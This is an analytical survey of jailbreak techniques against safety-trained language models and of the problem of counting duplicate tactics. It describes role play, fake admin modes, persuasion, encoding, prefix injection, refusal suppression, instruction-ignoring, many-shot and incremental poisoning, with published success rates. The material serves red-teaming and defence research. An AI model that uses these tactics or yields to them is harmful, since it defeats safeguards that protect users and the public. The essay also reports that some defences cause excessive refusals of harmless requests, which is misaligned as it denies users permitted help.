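# Telling jailbreak tactics apart: classes of technique against safety-trained language models and the problem of duplicates

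## What a jailbreak is and what it would take to count one tactic

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and many also run separate filters on inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) traces the word to operating systems, where it meant an exploit that gives a user more privileges than the system should grant.

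Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, and researchers still find jailbreaks for the newest models. Many new ones look much like old ones. This matters to a company that does not want to pay twice for reports of the same jailbreak, to a researcher assembling a test set, and to anyone who claims that a defence stops most known attacks, since that claim requires a count. These people usually want to count tactics. A tactic is a reusable way of getting past a model's protections, considered separately from the wording of any one prompt and the request it carries.

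*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak precisely enough for experiments. The attacker has a prompt P that asks for something the developers trained the model to refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. The attacker uses an ordinary chat interface and cannot see or change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Wei and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, so an attack can succeed even if the answer is useless. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses a broader definition that also covers tampering with the weights. Tampering leaves no modified prompt to compare with another, so the problem of duplicates mostly concerns attacks that modify the prompt.

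The distinction between tactic and request also dates to 2023, when Rao and colleagues treated the technique and the intended harm as independent dimensions, because a technique can serve many harms and the same harm can be pursued with many techniques. Two prompts that differ only in their forbidden request therefore share a tactic.

### The layers around a deployed model

A guardrail is any layer meant to stop harmful output. The innermost one is the model's own disposition to refuse. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions, and then give it safety training, in which they reward it for refusing harmful requests. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which distinguishes such changes to the model from external tools, chiefly classifiers. An input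 filter checks the user's prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists two further layers that some systems have: probes that read the model's internal activations, and interventions in how the model picks each next word.

A jailbreak must meet different requirements at each layer. To get past safety training, it must make refusal unlikely while keeping the request intelligible to the model. To get past an input filter, the prompt must look harmless to a separate program, which may assess its meaning or only how improbable its wording is. To get past an output filter, which may never receive the prompt, the answer must look harmless or be unreadable to the filter. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter model weaker than the model it protects is vulnerable here because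 it cannot flag text in an encoding it cannot decode.

Success at one layer need not help at the next. A fluent prompt passes a filter that looks for improbable strings, but its fluency does nothing against a classifier that reads for meaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the point as an identity. If a share $a$ of inputs gets past the first layer and a share $b$ of the same inputs gets past the second, the share that gets past both is

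$$ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the failures of the two layers. Suppose each layer lets through one input in ten. With unrelated failures, one in a hundred gets past both; with $r = 0.6$, more than six in a hundred do.

They then tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. With no safeguard, an automated search that evolves prompts over many generations succeeded in 74% of cases. A guard classifier cut this to 3%, a method that queries the model on scrambled copies of the prompt cut it to 65%, and the other five safeguards had no detectable effect. One of those five, a probe on the model's middle layer, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones very well but blocked none of the attack prompts, because the search had found prompts that the probe scored as harmless. A second kind of attack, in which a model rewrites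 its own prompts, got past the guard classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Vicuna is old and weakly trained for safety, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The finding that a safeguard's success depends on the attacker is harder to dismiss, and it means that a claim that a safeguard stops a tactic applies to a particular stack, model and adversary.

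Extra layers can also make a system refuse more harmless requests. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) tested a Llama model with an OpenAI classifier on both its input and its output. The system refused noticeably more requests on a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and an automated rewriting attack still succeeded more than half the time.

### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes to explain why safety training fails, an early account that later researchers keep returning to.

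They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker writes a prompt in which refusing would go strongly against the first two. Some attacks dictate how the answer opens, so that a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, and others forbid the usual forms of refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the part of each attack that was supposed to matter. On 32 harmful prompts taken from the developers' own safety tests, dictating the opening worked on GPT-4 in 22% of cases, against 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Forbidding refusals worked in 25% of cases, and inverting the same rules reduced that to zero. The gap between 22% and 6% is only five prompts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

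The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its refusals do not cover. The standard example is an encoding that the model learned to read during pretraining but that probably never appeared in its safety training. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when both question and answer were in such an encoding. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not follow the requests, and 91% of its outputs were unclear. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that a weaker one lacks the ability to follow.

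The two causes do not sort jailbreaks cleanly. The strongest attack in the study combined both, so it does not belong under either one alone. It succeeded in 94% of cases on GPT-4 and 81% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Even the encoding attack overlaps with competing objectives, because Wei and colleagues found that the beginning of an answer influences whether the model goes on to refuse, and an encoded beginning weakens that influence.

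These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and adds that why safeguards fail under particular attacks is still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adopts both causes and tests the second with compound attacks. "Hypothesis" seems the right word, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data or weights and conceded that their confirmation was indirect.

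### How software security counts bugs

Software companies have received duplicate bug reports for decades, and they have a workable rule for counting them. Two reports describe one bug if they share a root cause and one fix closes both. Suppose one researcher crashes a program with an oversized image and another crashes it with an oversized font. If both crashes come from the same missing length check, the two reports describe one bug.

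The best-known version of this rule belongs to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known security flaw an identifier. The programme used to count partly by type of vulnerability. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), from HSSEDI, a research institute working for the US Department of Homeland Security, recommended that it stop. The report observed that a type can be defined by cause, impact or method of attack, that the security community had never agreed which to use, and that working out the type took a lot of research. It proposed asking instead whether each flaw is "independently fixable".

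The 2018 version of MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, since replaced, states the test most plainly. A bug counts separately if the vendor could write a code fix that closes only that bug, whether or not it does. If the analyst cannot tell whether such a fix is possible, the bugs are counted as one.

The current version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026 and keeps the principle. The analyst should assign separate identifiers to independently fixable flaws, but only one identifier when in doubt. Conditions that depend on each other count as one flaw, as when one memory error can occur only after another. Products that share the vulnerable code share an identifier. If a fix is incomplete, the analyst may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. The rules explicitly leave the meaning of "independently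 fixable" to judgment.

So the test is looser than it appears, even for ordinary software. The security company Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) calls the definition too vague to use and cites two flaws in the web protocol HTTP/2 as evidence. Both flaws affected many products and neither had a single fix, but one received a single identifier for the protocol while the other received dozens, assigned product by product. Still, both sides in such disputes can point to code, though they disagree about how to divide it.

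### Why the same test fails for a trained model

A language model's tendency to refuse one request and answer another comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, so there is no faulty line of code to point to. The developer's main remedy is to adjust the weights again, which changes many behaviours at once.

Claude v1.3 is an example. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including ones that worked on GPT-4. Under these same attacks, the model also refused a harmless control request. For each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of the other attacks in the study still worked. By the CVE test, the role-play attacks look like one bug, since one round of training stopped them all. But the same training apparently also blocked some legitimate uses, which were not symptoms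 of that bug. More generally, *GUARD-SLM* (2026) reports that training-based defences can cause excessive refusals, and that several of them need expensive retraining that makes the model less useful.

A deeper difficulty is that the defender chooses how wide the fix is. A company could block the exact text of a reported prompt, train a classifier on a few hundred rewordings of it or on every kind of fictional framing it can think of, or use an output filter to withhold all answers on a topic. Under the first fix, each prompt counts as its own bug, while under the last, all jailbreaks for that topic count as the same bug, even if they share nothing but their subject. In software, the code limits which bugs a narrow patch can close together. For jailbreaks, the rule that two prompts are the same bug if one fix closes both can give almost any count, depending on which fix is considered.

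The test also fails if it counts root causes instead. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective itself and suggest that fully fixing the problem may require training models differently. If that is right, every jailbreak that exploits competing objectives has the same root cause, and no patch can fix it. The CVE rule for doubtful cases would also group jailbreaks together, because flaws get a single identifier when it is unclear whether they can be fixed separately, and with jailbreaks this is usually unclear. The programme might not issue even one identifier. Under its current rules, getting around "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a classifier that catches most harmful prompts fits that description well.

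OpenAI tells researchers on its bug bounty page that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

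A company may well be able to stop a reported jailbreak quickly, and that is a good reason to accept the report, but it does not mean that the jailbreaks blocked by the fix make up one tactic. If a classifier learns to block a class of jailbreaks from five examples, the boundary of that class depends on those examples and on how the classifier generalises from them. Another company's classifier would have a different boundary.

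### Five levels of sameness

Without a fix to settle whether two jailbreaks are the same, anyone who calls them the same has to say in what respect. People use at least five criteria, which range from narrow to broad.

| Level | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Every character | Nothing |
| Variant | The concrete way of carrying out a tactic, or a combination of tactics | Incidental wording and the forbidden request |
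| Tactic | The reusable way of getting past a guardrail | The concrete realisation |
| Family | The broad way of working, as some taxonomy defines it | The tactic |
| Underlying cause | The weakness that lets the attack succeed | Everything else |

A computer can check whether two jailbreaks match at the first level, exact text. The other levels need judgment, which gets harder where the answer matters most. Exact text is too narrow to be useful, since changing a comma would produce a new jailbreak. Underlying cause is too broad. The 2023 account has only two causes, so sorting by cause would leave only two jailbreaks.

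Real attacks do not always fit the table's nesting, which puts each variant inside one tactic and each tactic inside one family. Rao and colleagues note that one attack often combines several techniques, and when they sort the attacks from *Jailbroken*, they place the one based on poems in two of their five categories.

It can be hard to count jailbreak tactics. Suppose a company receives three reports of jailbreaks that obtain the same forbidden information from the same model. In report A, the model answers as a character in a story. In report B, it does the same with a different character and setting. In report C, the story is the same as in A, but the prompt requests the answer in an encoded form. The company has to decide whether these are one, two or three tactics.

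There are three texts, but it is harder to say how many tactics they use. A and B look like variants of one tactic, but if the company's next round of training stops A and not B, whoever sent B will say they were never the same. C is harder to classify. It could be A with a superficial addition, a combination of two known tactics, or a separate tactic because it gets past an output filter that would have caught A.

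Testing each part of an attack separately may not settle how many tactics it contains. Wei and colleagues obtained forbidden content from GPT-4 in 3% of cases with a plain request, 6% when they asked only for an encoded answer, 9% when they encoded only the question, and 34% when they did both. On its own, the encoded answer hardly counts as a tactic, but adding it to an encoded question raises the success rate from 9% to 34%. One could therefore defend a count of one, two or three tactics.

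## Seven families of jailbreak technique

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more detailed lists of jailbreak tactics. It sorts 50 tactics, which it calls strategies, into seven families. The researchers merged earlier classifications and refined the result using attacks that students made on a small Italian language model. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

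The total of 50 depends on what one counts. The taxonomy has three levels: families, strategies within each family, and subdivisions of some strategies. The revised version describes 31 strategies at the middle level, so a total of 50 must include entries from other levels. The count of 31 also depends on how finely the strategies are divided. For persuasion, Sorokoletova and colleagues started from a study by Zeng and colleagues that distinguished 40 techniques in 13 groups, and reduced these to the six strategies they thought most relevant to jailbreaks. If they had kept all 40, the middle level would have 65 entries for the same set of attacks.

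Each family has a defining "primary mechanism", the main way its prompts get past safeguards. The mechanism usually suggests which guardrail layer an attack mainly works against, though Sorokoletova and colleagues do not match the families to layers.

### Roles, permissions and reasons

Impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios put the request in a setting where the usual rules seem not to apply. In Role Play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a particular person or as an imaginary AI without restrictions. In Fictional Framing, the attacker puts the request inside a story, a joke or an imagined situation. In Benign Context Framing, the attacker presents the request as part of something respectable, such as academic research. These attacks exploit what a model has learned about how characters talk and what different settings permit. They work mainly against the model's own safety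 training and are much less effective against an output filter, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in any of these settings.

In privilege escalation, the attacker claims to have permission. A Sudo/Admin Mode prompt asserts that the model is running in a privileged mode. The name comes from the sudo command, which gives a user administrator's powers on many computers. In Jailbroken Model Simulation, the attacker asserts that someone has already removed the model's restrictions. Typographical Authority Simulation uses capitals and other visual cues to make a request look like an order. All three exploit the model's training to follow instructions from whoever is in charge, and the model cannot verify from the text alone who that is. They too work against safety training, but a separate filter that only classifies text has no privileged mode for the prompt to invoke.

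Privilege escalation is most similar to role play as an unrestricted AI. In role play, the attacker asks the model to pretend that it has no rules, while in privilege escalation the attacker tells the model that it actually has none. Changing one sentence can turn either technique into the other, and a prompt can easily use both.

Persuasion leaves the request as it is and adds a reason to grant it. Models learn patterns of social influence from human conversation, and attackers can exploit these patterns. In Authority and Norm-Based Persuasion, the attacker cites a real or invented expert. In Urgency and Scarcity-Based Persuasion, the attacker creates time pressure, and in Manipulative and Coercive Persuasion, the attacker threatens bad consequences. The family also includes plain repetition of an instruction, on the view that insisting is a form of social pressure. The request is often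 undisguised, so an input filter that checks meaning can still catch it. These attacks therefore also act mainly on safety training.

Persuasion is hardest to distinguish from Benign Context Framing. An attacker who claims to be doing academic research is using Benign Context Framing, while one who quotes a research institute on why the information matters is using persuasion. The difference seems to be that a frame changes the context the request appears to belong to, whereas persuasion gives the model reasons to answer it. Real prompts will often combine the two.

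### Crowding and disguise

Cognitive overload and attention misalignment attacks make the harmful request a small or awkward part of a larger task. In Context Saturation, the attacker buries the request in a very long prompt. In Mathematical and Decomposition Attacks, the attacker restates it as a formal problem or breaks it into pieces for the model to reassemble. In Indirect Task Deflection, the attacker asks for a program or another technical product that would achieve the forbidden aim indirectly. The family's name comes from human psychology, and Sorokoletova and colleagues did not test whether anything like overload happens inside the model. They claim that long or complicated contexts divert the model from its safety constraints, so the main target is again safety training. Decomposition can also defeat an input filter, because no single piece has to look harmful.

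Encoding and obfuscation attacks disguise the request. In Surface Obfuscation, the attacker misspells words or swaps characters. Linguistic Encoding moves the request into another script, a code, or a language that is rare in training data. Semantic Rewriting keeps ordinary language but replaces the words that would give the request away. These attacks exploit mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues described as the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered. Of the seven families, this one targets input filters most directly. If the attacker also gets the model to answer in code, the answer can get past an output filter too.

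The two families differ in whether the attacker changes the request or its surroundings. Removing the padding from a Context Saturation attack leaves a plain harmful request, whereas an encoded request stays disguised even on its own. This test does not work for decomposition, which has no padding to remove and resembles disguise as much as overload. Embedded Prompting, in which the attacker hides an instruction in a code comment, a data field or an image, is also hard to classify this way. Sorokoletova and colleagues place it under encoding but add that it often combines the two mechanisms.

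Lexical Techniques are short phrases or strings of characters, some found by computer search, that make a model more likely to comply. They are unusual in the encoding family because they do not have to hide anything. They presumably belong there because many of them look so unlike the text in safety training.

### Goals in conflict

Goal-conflicting attacks exploit competing objectives, the other cause that Wei and colleagues proposed. The family includes both kinds of attack they used to test it. In Prefix Injection, the attacker supplies or dictates the beginning of the answer, and in Refusal Suppression, the attacker forbids refusals. The family also includes Context Ignoring, in which the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. These attacks mainly target safety training, because a filter that only classifies text as harmful or harmless has no competing objectives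 to exploit.

Context Ignoring is close to privilege escalation, but it orders the model to drop its rules, whereas privilege escalation claims that the rules are already gone. The line between goal conflict and cognitive overload is much less clear. Objective Juxtaposition, a goal-conflicting strategy, combines legitimate objectives with harmful ones, and Distractor Instructions, an overload strategy, combines innocuous objectives with deceptive ones. These descriptions are so similar that the two names could be swapped. The strategies differ in the explanations of why they work. In a goal conflict, the harmless aim outweighs the safety training, while in overload it keeps the safety training from coming into play. A reader cannot tell from the prompt alone which of these happened.

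### Data poisoning by prompt alone

In machine learning, data poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data. The damage ends up in the weights and can affect everyone who uses the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) excludes data poisoning, which makes sense if the term has its usual meaning, because the attacker in the benchmark controls only the prompt.

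Sorokoletova and colleagues use the term for poisoning the conversation, which an attacker can do with prompts alone. A model bases each reply on everything in the conversation so far, and it can pick up a pattern from examples there without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. The attacker fills the conversation with material that makes a harmful answer look like the natural next step. The effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

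Many-Shot Jailbreaking uses a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Incremental Poisoning spreads the request over several turns that begin innocently and become more harmful. False Fact/Bias Instillation gives the model a false premise to build on. These techniques mainly target safety training, but Incremental Poisoning can also get past a filter that checks each message separately, because the harmful intent may show only in the sequence of messages.

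This family most resembles a form of persuasion called Repeated Request, in which the attacker claims that the model has already answered the same question. In Many-Shot Jailbreaking, the attacker shows examples of compliance instead of claiming that there were some. Incremental Poisoning also resembles decomposition, but the attacker raises the level of harm step by step instead of splitting one request into parts.

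*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, groups them by the attacker's intent and cautions that attacks with the same label share an objective but not necessarily a workflow. Two reports may therefore both count as Incremental Poisoning even if the attackers steer the conversation in very different ways.

### The student challenge

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried out the taxonomy on attacks by 48 master's students, who each had a two-hour session. The students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model that other Sapienza researchers had trained on Italian and English, and wrote mostly in Italian. Between them they worked on nine tasks, some of which had typical jailbreak goals, such as obtaining information that could cause physical harm. In others, students tried to elicit gender or ethnic bias, make the model invent facts, or extract a secret word that its system prompt (the operator's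 standing instructions) told it to withhold. The sessions produced 1,364 dialogues with about three attacking messages each, and 185 of the dialogues (13.6%) succeeded.

The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand and could assign several strategies to each. Of the three story-based reports discussed earlier, A and B would get the same label, and C would get an extra one for its encoded answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues write that most dialogues received more than one label, but they don't give an exact share. Their counts by family add up to 2,457 for 1,364 dialogues, an average of 1.8 families per dialogue. These counts don't show when a dialogue used two strategies from the same family.

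They report no measure of agreement between labellers, so nobody knows whether a second person would have chosen the same strategies. They had also refined the taxonomy using the same attacks that they then labelled with it, which gave it an advantage on this dataset. It is easier to agree on whether an attack succeeded than on which of 50 strategies a student used. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts at FAR.AI labelled 600 responses as jailbroken or not, and a second expert checked a fifth of them. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

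| Category | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
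| Automatic attacks (outside the families) | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Using some technique seems to have helped. Plain requests succeeded in 6.4% of dialogues, while all the others together succeeded in 14.2%.

The ranking of the families is much weaker evidence. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 23% for data poisoning, the top family, and about 6% to 15% for encoding, the bottom one. The real uncertainty is larger, because the dialogues came from only 48 people who chose their own methods. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time when they had to get around an arbitrary restriction, so a strategy they happened to use on that task would look better than it is. The project page for *Guarding the Guardrails*, which covers a slightly larger set of 1,398 dialogues, lists persuasion first with 17.1% and data poisoning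 second with 16.9%.

Success rates also vary more among strategies within a family than among the families themselves. Prefix Injection succeeded in 31.1% of the combined attacks that included it, while the overall rate for its family, goal conflict, is 11.9%. Knowing only an attack's family therefore gives a company little idea of how dangerous the attack is.

Combinations of techniques are relevant to the question of duplicates, but the samples are small. The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a group of prompts that circulated widely among early ChatGPT users. Sorokoletova and colleagues classify DAN as Fictional Framing plus elements of goal conflict, and it succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. They call Prefix Injection with Objective Juxtaposition the most effective pair, with 6 successes in 20 dialogues. That 30% success rate is no higher than the rate for combined attacks that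 include Prefix Injection in general, so these data do not show that adding Objective Juxtaposition helped.

Automatic attacks are not one of the families because the category describes how someone found a prompt, not how the prompt works. A program and a person can find the same tactic, and one program can find several. The students could not run automated searches, but they could try trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by computer. Sorokoletova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automated method. The first improves an attack using a signal such as whether the model complied, or the model's internal activations if the attacker has access to them. The second repeatedly varies a set of prompts and keeps the most successful. The third uses another language model to analyze why an attempt failed and propose a better one.

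This filing decision affected the results. The definition of Lexical Techniques includes triggers found by computer, so the researchers could have counted the 51 automatic attacks under encoding. That would have raised encoding's success rate from 9.4% to 13.2% and moved the family from last place to the middle of the table.

Encoding may also have done badly because the target was Minerva. A small model can fail to decode a disguised prompt, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in Wei and colleagues' tests, and Sorokoletova and colleagues describe no separate filter around Minerva that a disguise might have evaded. When Maple and colleagues tested eleven attacks on eight open-weight models, role-play and template attacks did best, along with a group they call wrappers and schemas. The name suggests that this group is close to Embedded Prompting, which the Sapienza taxonomy places in its least successful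 family.

These percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current models. In June 2026, AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* reported an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests against two Anthropic models. The best attack had a confirmed success rate of 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. The Opus 4.8 rate is close to the students' overall rate on Minerva, but the attackers in this campaign were programs that adapted to each response, while the students had two hours and a chat window.

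### Giving the taxonomy to a detector

Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested whether their taxonomy could help a model recognise jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer that the dialogue was benign. They left out the tasks about system prompts and secret words because they thought malicious intent was too subjective to judge there. GPT-5 did the test once without the taxonomy and once with it in the prompt.

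GPT-5 flagged 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It caught 13 attacks only with the taxonomy and two only without it, and missed 18 both times. This difference is unlikely to be chance (sign test, p = 0.007). The gain was largest, at 29.4%, on attempts to make the model invent facts, and very small on the task about non-physical harm.

But the test included no harmless dialogues, so a detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The long list of jailbreak strategies in the prompt may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks, or it may only have made GPT-5 more likely to call anything an attack, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Sorokoletova and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed attacks. This is harder to accept for a public chatbot, where nearly all conversations are harmless and even a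 low false-alarm rate would affect many people.

A second test is more relevant to telling tactics apart. GPT-5 read both sides of each dialogue, except for the model's last reply, and had to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. The researchers measured recall, the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also found.

| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy |
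|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Strategy | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Subdivision | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Recall rose at every level but stayed low. Even when given the list of families, GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the family labels on average. It may be bad at the task. It was also told to name only the techniques likely to succeed, and the labellers may have recorded others too. Or the labels may reflect choices that an outsider would not make, and a figure for agreement between human labellers would have helped to check this. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but a company could not have relied on it to sort incoming reports by tactic.

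### Choosing a primary mechanism

Text Completion as Instruction shows how much the choice of a primary mechanism can matter. The attacker asks the model to complete an unfinished text whose missing part is the forbidden content. Sorokoletova and colleagues place this under goal conflict because they treat it as a form of Instruction Masking, in which the attacker hides harmful content inside a harmless-looking task. They add that it overlaps with cognitive overload. One could even argue for encoding, because the attacker has changed the form of the request and an input filter that looks for harmful questions might not recognise it.

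Each placement implies a different explanation of why the attack works. If it is a goal conflict, the instruction to complete the text outweighs the safety training, so making completion optional should weaken the attack. If it is an overload attack, the surrounding task distracts the model from what the missing part would contain, so shortening and simplifying the text should weaken the attack even if the instruction stays equally firm. Wei and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they replaced a dictated opening with a neutral greeting. Sorokoletova and colleagues ran no such tests for their families.

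The results of such tests might also differ between models, in which case the attack would have no single primary mechanism. Without such tests, researchers who classify attacks by mechanism have to guess the mechanism from the prompt.

Allowing several labels per dialogue does not avoid the problem, because each strategy still belongs to only one family. Every dialogue with a text-completion attack counts towards goal conflict, but it counts towards cognitive overload only if it also contains a strategy from that family. If the researchers had placed text completion under cognitive overload instead, the counts and success rates of both families would have changed. A company that treats reports from the same family as duplicates would keep a text-completion attack and a Context Saturation attack as two items under the published taxonomy, but merge them under the alternative. MLCommons (2026)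 gives each attack exactly one place in its taxonomy, so a labeller has to choose where to put every composite attack.

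## How other taxonomies divide the same attacks

Text completion is hard to place only in a taxonomy based on mechanism. Rao and colleagues, who listed the same technique in 2023, classify attacks by the level of language they exploit. They call text completion "morpho-syntactic" because an unfinished sentence exploits sentence structure, whatever happens inside the model.

Rao and colleagues divide attacks into five levels, from spelling to social context. Orthographic attacks change how the text is written, for example by encoding it. Lexical attacks depend on particular words or strings, and morpho-syntactic attacks depend on sentence structure. Semantic attacks work through literal meaning, as when the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Pragmatic attacks depend on meaning that comes from context, and include role play, pleading and hiding one task inside another.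 Every attack has to mean something to the model, so Rao and colleagues reserve the semantic level for attacks in which meaning matters most.

### Other principles of division

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, wanted to compare attacks under equal conditions. They collected 17 and sorted them by whether the attacker alters the forbidden question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new prompt. One attack leaves the question alone and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other 16 fall into five categories:

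- human-based attacks, which use prompts that people have shared online
- obfuscation-based attacks, which disguise the question
- heuristic-based attacks, in which a program mutates existing prompts
- feedback-based attacks, in which a program uses a score or another signal to direct each change
- fine-tuning-based attacks, in which a specially trained model writes the prompts

Apart from obfuscation, these categories describe where a prompt came from and give little idea of what it contains.

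*SoK*, a survey of prompt security by Hong, Wu and colleagues (not the multi-turn jailbreak survey mentioned earlier, whose title begins the same way), covers 272 studies. It has three linked taxonomies, for attacks, defences and vulnerabilities. The attack taxonomy first divides attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the model's internals, then by method, with 22 categories at the lowest level. An attack gets every label that applies, plus labels for the vulnerabilities it seems to exploit.

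Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sort 43 published methods by the weakness each exploits. Their first tier asks whether the weakness comes from training or from the way the model generates text. The second tier names four weaknesses:

- Out-of-distribution: safety training rarely covered requests in this form, which is close to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.
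- Implicit pattern: the model learned human habits, such as staying in character or deferring to authority, that an attacker can exploit.
- Attention dilution: the rest of the prompt draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.
- Prefix dependency: once an answer has begun in a certain way, the model tends to continue it and does not go back to correct itself.

The third tier divides each weakness by how the attacker exploits it, which gives nine categories in all. A separate set of labels records practical matters, such as how many queries an attack needs.

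MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has the coarsest scheme, with "LLM Jailbreak" as a single technique. The entry's text, which MITRE D3FEND reproduces, mentions nine common strategies, but none has its own entry. ATLAS does have a separate entry for writing the prompt, *LLM Prompt Crafting*. It therefore groups attacks that share only their result, while separating two steps that one attacker takes with one prompt.

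### Three attacks in five schemes

The seven-family taxonomy puts three well-known techniques in separate families. Role play belongs to impersonation, encoding to the family of the same name, and gradual escalation over several turns to data poisoning. The other schemes place them as follows.

| Scheme | Role play | Encoding | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Pragmatic | Orthographic | Not listed |
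| Chu and colleagues | Human-based, if the prompt came from the internet | Obfuscation-based | No category of its own |
| *SoK* | Behaviour vulnerabilities; also role-play exploitation | Obfuscation and encoding | Gradual escalation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Usually implicit pattern plus attention dilution | Usually out-of-distribution plus attention dilution | Implicit pattern, attention dilution and prefix dependency (one example) |
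| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak |

Two of the schemes have no obvious place for gradual escalation. Rao and colleagues wrote before the best-known attacks of this kind appeared, and they define a jailbreak as a malicious input added to a developer's prompt, which does not account for a sequence of messages. Chu and colleagues tested several programs that query a model many times, but only to improve a single prompt. Hong and colleagues point out that such repeated attempts do not form a conversation. Zhou and colleagues use one label, "iterative", for both repeated attempts and gradual escalation.

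Some taxonomies group pairs of attacks that others separate. The seven-family taxonomy puts role play and persuasion in different families, and Hong and colleagues also list them as different vulnerabilities. Rao and colleagues put both at the pragmatic level, and Zhou and colleagues treat both as implicit patterns. Chu and colleagues use obfuscation to cover both translating a request into a language that is rare in training data and writing it in a standard computer encoding. Zhou and colleagues group these two techniques at the second tier of their taxonomy but separate them at the third.

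The taxonomies disagree most about GCG and PAIR, two automated attacks. GCG uses a model's internals to find a string of near-gibberish that makes compliance more likely. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a fluent prompt until the target model complies. Chu and colleagues call both feedback-based because each improves its prompt in response to a signal. Hong and colleagues separate them at the first division because only GCG needs access to the model's internals.

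Researchers can disagree about what a single attack consists of. Chu and colleagues describe DrAttack as the use of seemingly harmless synonyms and classify it as obfuscation, while Hong and colleagues classify it as decomposition because it splits the request into parts.

### Why the schemes disagree

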